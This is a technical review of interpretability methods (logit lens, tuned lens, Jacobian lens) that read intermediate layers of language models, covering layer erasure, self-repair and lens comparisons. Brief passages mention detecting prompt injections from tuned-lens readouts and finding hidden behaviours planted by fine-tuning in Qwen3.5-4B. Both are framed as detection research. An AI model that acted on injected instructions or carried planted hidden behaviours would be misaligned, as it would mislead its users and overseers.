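A single head in a tiny model can't show how common erasure is, but Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, which covers seven families of open models. They calculated the cosine similarity between the updates of every pair of layers over about 100,000 tokens of text. If layers only added new content or reinforced old content, the values would be zero or positive. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Updates from layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way.

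A cosine similarity of −0.2 means that the second of two equally long updates removes a fifth of the first. Even this partial reversal is very unlikely to arise by chance, because random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, the number in Llama 3.1 8B, typically have cosine similarities within 0.02 of zero. The opposition is also learned during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it 5 percent of the way through training, but it was visible by 21 percent and kept growing. In an intervention, the correction grew stronger roughly in line with the strength of the preceding layer's update.

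Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as one layer proposing content and the next removing whatever doesn't fit the context. Numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on the surrounding text, have the most corrections. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break averages 12.4 corrected updates, compared with 7.6 for "sustainability". The cosine values alone don't establish that the removed content was a proposal, since a layer might also remove something that has already served its purpose. Either way, a readout taken between two such layers includes content that the next layer will partly remove.

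GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show this opposition. Much of the detailed work on the logit lens used GPT-2, whose readouts may be a poor guide to those of newer models. In models that do show the opposition, it is strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, and readouts from those depths are the most likely to include short-lived content.

### Self-repair

When researchers delete part of a network, later components often make up for some of the loss. McGrath and colleagues found that when they deleted one attention layer, another compensated, and they named this the Hydra effect. It appeared even in models trained without dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network and so might teach models to build such backups. Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied the effect further in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*.

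The Paris example contains one form of repair. Deleting a contribution of 5 lowers the output by only 2 because the layer that counteracted it no longer does so. McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the repair works this way in a task where GPT-2 Small has to name the person who receives something. One prompt introduces John and Mary and ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". Three heads copy "John" to the output. When those heads are deleted, many later heads contribute more to the lead of "John" over "Mary". Two copy-suppressing heads account for 39 percent of this increase, since they no longer have a prediction of "John" to suppress.

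Much of the rest comes from backup heads, which contribute little in a normal run. They attend less to a name when the three heads are already copying it, so when those three are deleted, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it themselves. σ can also fall after a deletion, which adds to the repair.

The signal that determines whether the backup heads take over also lies mostly in directions that the lens's score for "John" doesn't reflect. To test which part of the three heads' output controls the backup heads, McDougall and colleagues removed the part that lines up with the unembedding of "John", which is the only part that contributes to that score. This made little difference to most backup heads.

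Self-repair also makes deletion a poor test of whether a model uses the content a readout shows. If deleting that content barely changes the output, the later layers may not use it, or they may normally use it but compensate when it is missing.

### How much the later layers change

All these effects matter less if the later layers change little. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured this in Llama 3.1 70B by comparing the length of each layer's update with the length of the state it is added to. They mostly used ten random grade-school mathematics problems. The ratio of update to state is fairly steady through the first half of the network, drops sharply around the middle and rises again in the last few layers.

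The direction of the updates changes at the same depth. Through most of the first half of the layers, updates tend to point against the existing state, which suggests that they erase parts of it. In the second half, they tend to reinforce it. The logit lens's readouts also start to approach the final output around the midpoint, measured by KL divergence and by overlap in the top five tokens.

The researchers then skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half has little effect on what the layers above it compute, and almost none on later positions in the text, apart from some special layers at the very top. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token and doesn't compute intermediate results for later layers to use.

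The case for early readouts is strongest if the upper half of a network makes small, largely independent adjustments to a prediction that is already in place. Leaving some of them out then changes the prediction only slightly. The readout is a slightly rougher version of the output, and the suppression and repair in the layers above it affect only its details.

In the same experiments, however, skipping a late layer affected the model's output about as much as skipping an early one, so the late layers are not dispensable. Small updates can also add up. Forty updates, each 5 percent as long as the initial state and all pointing in the same new direction, sum to a vector twice as long as that state. The last few layers, where suppression neurons are most common, make larger updates, so a readout from just below them omits some of the largest changes in the upper half of the model.

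Whether an adjustment counts as small also depends on the tokens being compared. If σ stays the same, the readout's top token remains on top only if its lead over each rival is larger than the amount the later updates subtract from that lead. In the Paris example, the lead is 2 and the later layer subtracts 3, so the top token changes. An update with a large norm can preserve the order of two tokens if it shifts both scores equally, while one with a small norm can reverse a narrow lead. Average closeness across a set of problems therefore doesn't show whether the order changes on a particular prompt.

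Csordás and colleagues also tested whether models rely more on later layers when problems are harder. They used mathematics problems of graded difficulty and questions that require several factual steps, with 20 examples at each level. The depth at which layers mattered did not change with difficulty. This does not support the assumption that a readout will show the steps of a longer problem at successively later layers. As they acknowledge, however, other studies have traced mechanisms that span several layers. A measure averaged over layers and examples could miss such mechanisms.

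In a further experiment, they trained linear maps to predict the states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a separately trained 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more, smaller steps. A layer's number therefore means little when comparing readouts across models, and stopping ten layers early should skip less of the work in a deep network than in a shallow one.

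*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extends these measurements to Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including base models, instruction-tuned models and models trained to reason at length. It finds that models under-use their depth across sizes, kinds of training and tasks. One of its measures is the logit lens, so the result supports the lens less strongly than it might seem to. If the lens fails in the lower layers for some other reason, such as a change of coordinates, those layers would appear to do more than they do, and the upper layers would appear only to refine the prediction. The paper calls for better-validated measures. The skipping experiments of Csordás and colleagues avoid this problem because they don't depend on the lens.

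Lee and colleagues provide a more direct test of what truncation costs at each depth. They worked with features, directions in the residual stream that a separately trained network called a sparse autoencoder had picked out. They strengthened one feature at a time while the model continued neutral openings such as "Findings show that", and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the ranking. They then checked what percentage of those tokens each method had predicted. For Gemma-3-1B, which has 26 layers, the averages over 100 features at each depth were:

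| Layer | Direct effect only (logit lens) | Plus effects through one later module | All direct and indirect effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 13 | 3.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 17 | 15.4 | 17.4 | 16.1 |
| 22 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 15.6 |

At layer 7, the direct effect predicts almost nothing, and including the indirect effects raises the score more than fourfold. By layer 22, the lens does best. Lee and colleagues attribute the reversal to how indirect effects vary with context. They estimate these effects from a sample of texts, which adds noise, and near the top of the network that noise outweighs the small indirect effect that remains.

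The lens is most accurate near the output, where a readout adds least to what the output already shows. It misses much more in the middle layers, where researchers hope to find steps that the output doesn't reveal. Even the best score in the table, 18.3 percent, is fewer than five of the 25 tokens. These figures concern single directions, which the model may handle differently from a whole state. The evidence from Csordás and colleagues that readouts approach the output from the midpoint onwards comes from whole states. The two results don't conflict, because a readout of a whole state can match the output fairly well while misrepresenting what one direction in that state does.

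## The tuned lens, a readout trained to predict the output

Some of the later updates that the logit lens omits may only move existing information to the coordinates that the unembedding reads. Suppose the unembedding takes the score for Paris from a state's first coordinate and the score for Rome from its second, but layer 10 stores them the other way round. A layer-10 state of (1, 5) then favours Paris, and the later layers add (4, −4) to give (5, 1), which the unembedding reads correctly. Without that update, the logit lens ranks Rome first. The tuned lens applies a trained map at each layer, which can swap the coordinates. But the map is trained to match the model's final output, so it may also learn to perform computation that the later layers would have done.

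### Where the logit lens fails

Belrose and colleagues, who introduced the tuned lens in 2023, began with models on which the logit lens works badly. In 2021 nostalgebraist had found that the logit lens extracts little of use from GPT-Neo. Keeping the network's last layer, so that only the layers in between were skipped, helped only in part. Even with this fix, the GPT-Neo-2.7B passage had no interpretable readouts before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other open models, the top token in more than half of the layers is often the input token itself rather than a plausible next word.

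Belrose and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to what they call representational drift, in which different layers represent the same feature differently. As evidence, they computed for each layer of Pythia 12B a covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together across a body of text. Two outlier coordinates that appear at layer 4 dominate these matrices. With them removed, the matrices become steadily less alike the farther apart the layers are. This is consistent with representational drift but doesn't prove it, because covariance also changes when layers add new content.

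The logit lens is also skewed towards some tokens. The researchers averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the lens and once for the model's output, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The outputs of the small Pythia 160M and the large Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

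"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" argues that this skew rules out reading the sequence of logit-lens readouts as a belief that changes with new evidence. A rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a direction an observer can predict. If the lens always gives "the" too little probability at layer 10, anyone who knows this can bet against it and win on average.

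### The map and its training

If the later updates that the logit lens omits are far from zero on average, then the network may have come to rely on that average, and a state without it is unlike anything the last step normally receives. Belrose and colleagues therefore first add a learned vector b_ℓ, the bias, to the state. They then multiply the state by a learned matrix A_ℓ, which can rotate, stretch or mix its coordinates:

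p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The tuned lens is the same as the logit lens when A_ℓ is the identity matrix and b_ℓ is zero. It leaves the model's final normalization and unembedding unchanged. Barez and colleagues omit the normalization from the formula, as some papers do for the logit lens.

Training leaves the model frozen and adjusts only A_ℓ and b_ℓ, separately for each layer. For each position in a text, the model's own output p_L is the target, and training minimizes the average of

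KL(p_L ‖ p_ℓ)

The lens's training loss does not depend on the true next word. If the text continues with "war" but the model gives "war" only a 10 percent probability, the loss is lowest when the lens also gives it 10 percent.

Each map starts as the identity, so training starts from the logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens. Training the maps for a whole model takes less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics processors. The researchers also tried training a new unembedding for each layer. This has far more parameters, but it needed more data and often predicted text less well.

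### What the original tests found

The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens across the models tested, which had up to 20 billion parameters. It was also much less skewed, and it gave readable words on GPT-Neo at depths where the logit lens didn't. A map trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with only a modest loss, but maps transferred less well between layers whose covariance matrices were less alike. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it.

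The reduction in skew follows almost directly from the training. If a bias can shift every token's logit freely, the loss is lowest only when each token's average probability in the readout equals its average in the output. The tuned lens's bias has fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens, and it passes through the normalization, so the averages match only approximately. The betting argument doesn't apply to the tuned lens because training removed the skew, but removing the skew isn't enough to make its readouts beliefs.

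Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens and the model rely on the same features. They searched for the direction in the residual stream whose removal changes the lens's readout most, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. To remove a direction, they replaced the state's component along it with that component's average over the dataset. They then removed the same directions from the model's own states and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model.

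Another experiment, on Pythia 160M, tested whether the readout and the model's output change in the same way. The researchers replaced the part of a state that lies along the ten most influential directions with the corresponding part from a different text, then compared the resulting changes in the readout and the output. These changes agreed more in later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

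They also used the readouts to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the input to take over the model. On five of nine tasks, the sequence of tuned-lens readouts separated attacked prompts from normal ones perfectly or almost perfectly. But a standard method that measures how unusual a middle-layer state is, without decoding any words, did equally well on those five. The tuned lens beat it on only one of the nine.

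### Linear shortcuts

At about the same time, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) fitted a similar map by linear regression in *Jump to Conclusions*. They ran 9,000 Wikipedia sentences through a model, recorded the states at a random position in each, and found the matrix that predicts the last layer's state from an earlier layer's with the smallest squared error. Unlike the tuned lens, their map has no bias vector and is fitted to the final state rather than the final probabilities. It also takes much less computation to fit.

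On the 48-layer GPT-2, the map's top token matched the model's 28 to 45 percent of the time in early layers. The map beat the unmapped state by more than 20 percentage points at every layer up to the 44th. The map also helped with BERT, a model that fills in masked words. In a manual check, 85.4 percent of the map's top-five tokens fitted the sentence grammatically, compared with 52.8 percent without the map.

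Yom Din and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 and BERT often predict their final output already in early layers. The agreement figures show that a matrix can often recover the output from early states. Like tuned lens results, however, they don't show whether the model has already made the prediction by then.

### Supplying what the later layers would compute

Consider the prompt "The currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is". Suppose that a middle-layer state contains "France" and "currency" but that no layer has yet combined them. In the text used to train the lens, states containing "France" tend to come before outputs such as "euro" and "Paris", and states containing "currency" before "euro" and "yen". The trained map might therefore assign these scores:

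| Content of the state | euro | Paris | yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| currency | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Among these three tokens, "euro" gets 79 percent. The map has done the last step by addition, so the readout gives the right answer before the model has computed it, and the intermediate concept, "France", doesn't appear.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), a public review that Anthropic commissioned, makes the same objection in general terms. Regression finds the best guess of the final layer's contents from the current state, and that guess includes related concepts that the later layers would compute. The reviewer describes the tuned lens as regression between states, a description that fits Yom Din and colleagues' method better, but the argument applies to both.

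A related problem is that a classifier trained on correct answers can learn facts that the model lacks. To remove any incentive for this, Belrose and colleagues trained the lens to predict the model's output instead. But the output depends on the whole network, so training still rewards the lens for learning what the layers above ℓ compute.

The causal tests don't settle the matter either. Removing "France" from the state in the example would lower "euro" in both the readout and the model's output. The lens and the model rely on the same direction, so both change in the same way, even though the model has yet to carry out a step that the lens skips.

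The tuned lens applies the same map at a given layer for every prompt, processes each position separately, and, apart from the final normalization, computes only weighted sums of coordinates. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), a study of attention heads that fetch information from earlier text, points out that the tuned lens can't capture nonlinear processing by later layers. If a head's output aligns with the answer only after a later multilayer perceptron has transformed it, the tuned lens misses that contribution, as does the logit lens.

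The tuned lens can also recover a prediction that the model's output partly hides, at least in a task where the next-token prediction is itself the thing of interest. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 models on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process for which the true probability of each next token is known. Tuned-lens readouts from early-to-middle layers came closer to those probabilities than the models' own outputs did. The lens was trained to match the output, not the true probabilities, so the better prediction must come from information in the intermediate states. Later layers moved away from this prediction, perhaps because they apply patterns learned from ordinary text. Intermediate concepts are harder to recover because the lens's training doesn't reward showing them.

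### Skipped steps in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic tested the tuned lens on such concepts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares it with the logit lens and with their own Jacobian lens, which they don't train to match the output. They number the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 100, so a layer's number is its depth in percent.

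One prompt requires the model to work out "Mars" to reach the answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, and in some layers it also showed "Mars", ranked below other candidates for the output.

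In a larger comparison, the researchers used six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts and checked how high each lens ranked the concept at any layer. The tuned lens did worst overall. It ranked almost none of the concepts highly on two of the sets, where the readout position came just before a full stop or a line break. A lens trained to predict the next token is unlikely to show anything else there. A good score on this test is a poor guide to how well a lens predicts the model's output. On output prediction, the tuned lens came first at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network.

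Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens picks up early signs of what kind of token the answer will be, then gives the most likely token of that kind. If so, it might give "red" at layer 38 because red is a common colour, not because it has learned a shortcut from Mars to its colour. A prompt about Neptune would help to distinguish these explanations. If the lens still gave "red" at layer 38 and changed to "blue" only later, its early output would be based on the kind of answer expected. If it gave "blue" at layer 38, it would be using information about the planet.

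In roughly the first third of the network, layers 0 to 33, the researchers found that the linear part of the tuned lens, A_ℓ, is effectively the identity. When they removed the bias vector, b_ℓ, the tuned lens's readouts became almost the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens's advantage in predicting the output at these depths therefore comes almost wholly from the bias, which is the same for every prompt.

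At these depths, the tuned lens doesn't translate between coordinate systems. If Anthropic's maps started from the identity, as those of Belrose and colleagues did, training barely changed them. Perhaps the early states hold little information about the next token that a linear map can use. Longer training might also have moved A_ℓ further from the identity.

### Frequent words as early guesses

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, interpret early tuned-lens readouts differently. They applied Belrose and colleagues' published maps to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. In Pythia 6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens ranked first for more than 75 percent of the passages at the first layer, compared with about a third in the final output. Across models, the final output replaced about 60 to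 80 percent of the early top-ranked tokens.

The paper calls this "guess-then-refine". In the early layers, where little context is available, the model predicts common words, and later layers replace them with words that fit. The paper acknowledges that the tuned lens itself might be producing the common words, especially since the logit lens gives mostly rare tokens in the same layers, and it offers several checks.

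One is a patching experiment that doesn't use the lens. The researchers ran the model on a sentiment question whose valid answers were "positive" and "negative", and copied its state at the answer position into a run on a multiple-choice question with the options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they copied an early-layer state, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied a late one. This supports their account that the model first identifies the valid options in multiple-choice tasks and then chooses among them. The tuned lens predicted the depth at which the answer switched well in three models but not in Llama 3 8B, where "neutral", which wasn't an option, kept appearing among the top tokens.

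The patching experiment shows that the two phases do not exist only in the lens. It gives no evidence about whether an early state in ordinary text contains a guess such as "the".

Gupta and colleagues compared average probabilities for the frequent words themselves. The tuned lens gives common tokens about as much probability in early layers as the final output does, so it isn't inflating their total. But a readout that ignored the prompt could also pass this check. If it always gave every token its average probability in the model's output, the averages would match perfectly, yet the same common token would rank first every time. Training makes the averages match, just as it reduces the skew.

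They also argue that a fault in the lens would show up at every depth, because the same loss trains every layer's map, whereas common words dominate only in the early layers. But the same loss can produce different errors at different depths. A map that can extract little from a state does best by falling back on average word frequencies, and it needs this fallback less as the states come to hold more about the next word.

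Their strongest check on the frequent words is a retraining experiment. KL divergence gives frequent tokens more influence on training, so the maps might have learned to handle only those. The researchers trained new maps in which "the" had a thousandth of its usual influence, about that of a much rarer word. "The" was still the second most common top-ranked token in early layers, which rules out its own heavy weight in training as the explanation. However, other common words kept their full influence. Macocco and colleagues found that a few coordinates can push predictions towards common words as a group, so a bias learned from "of" and "and" might make "the" more likely too. Reducing the influence of all the frequent tokens at once would be a better test.

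### Whether both accounts can hold

None of these checks separates the state's contribution, A_ℓ h_ℓ, from the bias's, b_ℓ, so the findings from Claude and from the four open models are compatible. The models differ and no published experiment connects them, so the following is inference. Gupta and colleagues observed that early tuned-lens readouts consist mostly of common words that later layers replace. That observation would hold even if the words came from the bias, but their further claim, that the words reflect what the early states contain, would be wrong.

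The readouts in the open models can't come from a constant alone. A constant readout would have the same top token for every passage, but the top tokens in these models vary, and about 10 percent of the early ones aren't among the thousand most frequent tokens. If the top token were always "the", the final output would replace it in as few as 80 percent of cases only if "the" made up a fifth of all final predictions, but the ten most frequent tokens together make up about a third. So the early states probably affect the readouts, perhaps through simple word pairs such as "of the".

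If the bias supplies the common words, it could also explain some of the same study's other results. Gupta and colleagues found that when the model's output is a determiner such as "the", that token first reaches the top of the readout around layer 5 on average, compared with around layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. They conclude that models finish easy words early. But a lens that favours "the" on every prompt will appear to predict it early whenever the output is "the". The bias is a less likely explanation for the last token of a three-token answer, such as "City" in "New York City", because a constant wouldn't favour that token. In Pythia 6.9B it appears around layer 12 of 32, just beyond the first third of the network, and in Claude the bias accounts for the lens's advantage only within that first third.

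Removing b_ℓ from the maps that Gupta and colleagues used and counting the top-ranked tokens again would show how much the bias contributes. If rare tokens took over, as they do with the logit lens, then the frequent words came from the bias. If the frequent words stayed, that still wouldn't prove that the model had made a guess about the particular passage. The average state at a layer, m_ℓ, can act as a second bias:

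A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ = A_ℓ (h_ℓ − m_ℓ) + (A_ℓ m_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Only the first term on the right varies with the prompt. Belrose and colleagues raise a similar concern about deleting directions. A trained readout can rely on a component that is large but nearly constant, so they replaced such components with averages instead of zeros. A researcher could give the lens m_ℓ in place of h_ℓ and compare how well it predicts the model's output from each. Any improvement with h_ℓ would measure what the lens gets from the individual passage.

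If the bias turned out to supply nearly all of the frequent words in the early readouts, those readouts would still be evidence that the early states hold little information about the next token that an affine map can extract. Training would otherwise have used that information to lower the loss. But the readouts wouldn't show that the model predicts "the" at layer 1 and revises that prediction in later layers.

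## The Jacobian lens, a readout built from the average effect of later layers

The Jacobian lens, like the tuned lens, multiplies an intermediate state by a matrix before applying the model's last step. Researchers calculate this matrix by measuring how small changes to an intermediate state affect the states at the end of the network, rather than training it to match the model's output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find concepts that a model could put into words at some point, even if its next token is something else.

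### Derivatives in place of layers

A derivative is the change in an output per unit of change in an input, for a very small change. In the example of Paris and Rome, a later layer subtracts 60 percent of the Paris score it receives. Raising the early score by 0.1 raises the final score by 0.04, so the derivative is 0.4. The layer leaves Rome's score alone, so its derivative is 1. A Jacobian is a matrix of such derivatives, with a row for each output coordinate and a column for each input coordinate. Here it has two rows:

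(0.4, 0)

(0, 1)

Multiplying the early scores (5, 3) by this matrix gives (2, 3), the model's real final scores. The logit lens ranks Paris first, but a readout that includes the Jacobian ranks Rome first, as the model does. The match is exact because this layer is linear. In a real network the derivatives vary from state to state, so a single matrix can only summarize them.

### Building the lens

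Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues start with 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text that resembles a model's training data. They run the model on each sequence and calculate how the state at layer ℓ and position t affects the final state at position t′. Attention carries information forward, so t′ can be t itself or any later position. They then average the resulting matrices:

J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)

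To read a state, they multiply it by this average and apply the model's own last step:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, J_ℓ h_ℓ is just h_ℓ and the formula is the logit lens.

The derivatives come from backpropagation, which also calculates gradients during training. One backward pass gives one row of the matrix for every layer at once, so each prompt needs one pass per coordinate of the state. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens needed only ten prompts to beat the other two lenses at finding intermediate concepts, and more prompts helped only modestly. Early layers need more text. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering analysis that used GPT-2 Medium, measured about four times as much estimation error at layer 4 as at layer 20.

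Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that the reference code differs slightly from the published formula. It sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, and it skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where states are atypical. Summing gives more weight to source positions near the start of a text, because more positions follow them. The change in the overall scale of J_ℓ has practically no effect, because the final normalization discards length. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the default lens measures effects on the state just before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes added noise. Like the logit lens, it therefore omits the last layer.

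The formula also multiplies the whole state by J_ℓ without adding a constant term, unlike a first-order jet or the tuned lens. If the later layers raise the logits of common words by the same amount on every prompt, that boost has zero derivative, so the Jacobian lens leaves it out. J_ℓ h_ℓ is therefore not an estimate of the final state, even on average.

### What the ranking means

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues describe the lens's top tokens as words that the model's internal state inclines it to say, now or later, on average across contexts. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the lens to compare how different models recognize danger, warns against treating the token ranking as a next-token prediction.

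In one example, Claude has to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through "crookedly", the lens shows "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", which appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The next token Claude writes, "edly", appears only in the last few layers. In many similar trials, the researchers asked the model to think of a number or a member of some category. The target almost never appeared without the instruction, so the readout responds to what the model has been asked to work on.

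The formula alone supports the claim that, in typical contexts, a state like this one tends to make "seven" more likely somewhere in the text that follows. Showing that Claude uses "seven" on this prompt requires an intervention.

### Why not use regression?

In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Neel Nanda argues from first principles for preferring derivatives to regression. Regression estimates what the final layer will contain given that the model is now thinking about, for example, basketball, and this includes related concepts that later layers would compute. A derivative measures what the model would be more likely to say if it thought about basketball infinitesimally more. A change that small doesn't trigger the later nonlinear steps, he argues, so the derivative shows what is in the state without further processing.

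A small example shows how this can work. Let x be the strength of "France" in a state, and suppose that x is 0 in nine contexts out of ten and 4 in the tenth. "France" keeps its score of x to the end. A later layer also adds 3 to the score of "euro" for every unit of x above 2. When x is 4, the results are:

| | Multiplier from x to "euro" | "France" | "euro" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's final scores | | 4 | 6 |
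| Regression | 1.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Average derivative | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |

Regression fits a line through the two cases and gets the output exactly right, with "euro" on top. The derivative is 0 in nine contexts and 3 in the tenth, which averages to 0.3, so "France" stays on top. Regression predicts the output better here, but it doesn't show the intermediate concept.

Averaging derivatives filters out steps that are inactive in most contexts, but it doesn't filter out all further processing. In the example, if the layer added 1.5 to "euro" for every unit of x, with no threshold, the derivative would be 1.5 in every context, and the Jacobian lens would also put "euro" first.

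Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, derive a condition under which the two methods give the same matrix. If the states h follow a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional bell curve, and f is the function that the remaining layers compute, then

average of J_f(h) = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov stands for covariance and J_f(h) is the Jacobian of f at h. The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares regression. The strength of "France" in the example is far from Gaussian, because it is usually zero, and that is why the two multipliers differ. Yan and colleagues treat the difference as an error in the Jacobian lens, because they take the best linear prediction of future final states as the target. On Nanda's argument, the same difference is an advantage. Which view is right depends on whether the lens is supposed to predict the output or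 show what the state contains.

The equation also treats the output as a function of one state, although later outputs depend on states at many positions. Suppose two positions both contain "Paris" but later layers copy it from only the first. Regressing the output on the second position's state would still give a nonzero coefficient, because the two states vary together. The derivative with respect to the second state would be zero, because it holds the first state fixed. Regression and the derivative would therefore differ even if every state were Gaussian.

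### The contribution of later tokens

Nanda also explains why effects on later positions should matter. Earlier research suggests that, given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves "basketball" and other facts, such as "Chicago", at "Jordan", before it has to name a sport. The next token is "plays", so a readout aimed at the next token is unlikely to rank "basketball" highly. J_ℓ includes effects on all later positions, and "basketball" is much more likely to come up at one of those.

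Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested versions of the lens that include only the effect on the same position or only the effects on later positions. They describe the results as fairly consistent across versions. Nanda interprets them differently, noting that the same-position versions beat the logit lens only mildly and so most of the measured gain comes from later tokens. Nanda adds that, according to the researchers, even the same-position lens looks better than the logit lens in the late middle layers. The researchers' scores would largely fail to reflect this advantage, because a concept is usually still present in later layers, where the logit lens can detect it.

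Yan and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B, with the same six kinds of task. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which an intermediate concept reached the top ten. The full lens averaged 18.7, a version with only same-position effects averaged 17.1, and a version with only effects on later positions averaged 15.0. On factual questions that take more than one step, the later-positions version did as well as the full lens (16.8 against 16.6), while the same-position version averaged 13.3. This fits the Michael Jordan example, since such questions depend on facts that the model retrieves at one position and uses at another. The comparison has no logit-lens score, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain over the logit lens comes from later tokens.

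### Finding known intermediate concepts

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts: multi-step factual questions, prompts in other languages, arithmetic with an order of operations, misspelled words, rhyming poetry, and passages that evoke a concept without naming it. *R-Lens*, a forum post on a modified version of the method, gives examples from similar sets. The passage "She couldn't buy groceries anymore without strangers whispering, pointing, and holding up their phones" should bring up "fame", and the first line of a couplet that ends in "fog" should bring up "dog".

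The score is based on pass@k, the share of concepts that reach the top k tokens in at least one layer at a position chosen beforehand. If the best ranks of four concepts are 1, 3, 12 and 200, pass@1 is 25 percent, pass@10 is 50 percent and pass@100 is 75 percent. The researchers plot pass@k against the logarithm of k and take the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1.

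The Jacobian lens came first on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on the factual questions and the evocative passages, and substantial on the other four. The web tutorial *The Jacobian lens* repeated the comparison on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a much smaller model, using matrices calculated from 100 passages of Wikipedia text:

| Prompt set | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 0.781 | 0.432 |
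| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Factual questions with several steps | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Other languages | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Evocative passages | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The last two rows are close to zero for both lenses, perhaps because those tasks are too hard for a model of this size. The other four rows show that the advantage doesn't require a model as large as Claude.

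Pass@k uses only the concept's best rank across layers. With ten places at each of 25 layers, random rankings of 50,000 tokens would score a hit about 0.5 percent of the time. But a lens that shows the concept at just one layer gets full credit, even if it shows misleading words at the other 24. A researcher who doesn't know the concept in advance has to pick it out of all 25 lists. Nanda expects many false positives and would like data on how common they are.

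Petrowitsch and colleagues found one such problem while looking for hidden behaviours they had planted in Qwen3.5-4B by fine-tuning. They decoded directions in which the fine-tuned model's weights differed from the original's, and checked how high each lens ranked a word that names the hidden behaviour. The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings when measured by the median rank across layers. It rarely did better when they combined the layers into one ranking, because it ranked the same unrelated tokens highly in many layers. The test decoded differences in weights, but these tokens could also mislead someone reading the states of a running model.

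### Agreement at different depths

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the lenses' token directions and readouts on ordinary text. Each lens assigns every token a direction in the residual stream, and a state scores higher on a token the more it points in that direction.

In layers 0 to 33 of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the three lenses almost never agree on the top token. The Jacobian lens's directions occupy only a small part of the space, so they are nearly at right angles to those of the other two lenses. From about layer 38 to layer 58, their cosine similarity with the logit lens's directions rises rapidly from near zero to about 0.7. The readouts still differ widely, because a similarity of 0.7 leaves about half of a direction's squared length unshared, which is enough to change which tokens rank highest. These are the layers where the Jacobian lens most often finds concepts that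 the logit lens misses.

Between layers 62 and 92, the logit lens also begins to show intermediate concepts, and its readouts become more like those of the Jacobian lens. The tuned lens still shows the likely output instead. In the last few layers, all three lenses show the same next token. The choice between the logit lens and the Jacobian lens therefore matters most in the middle of the network.

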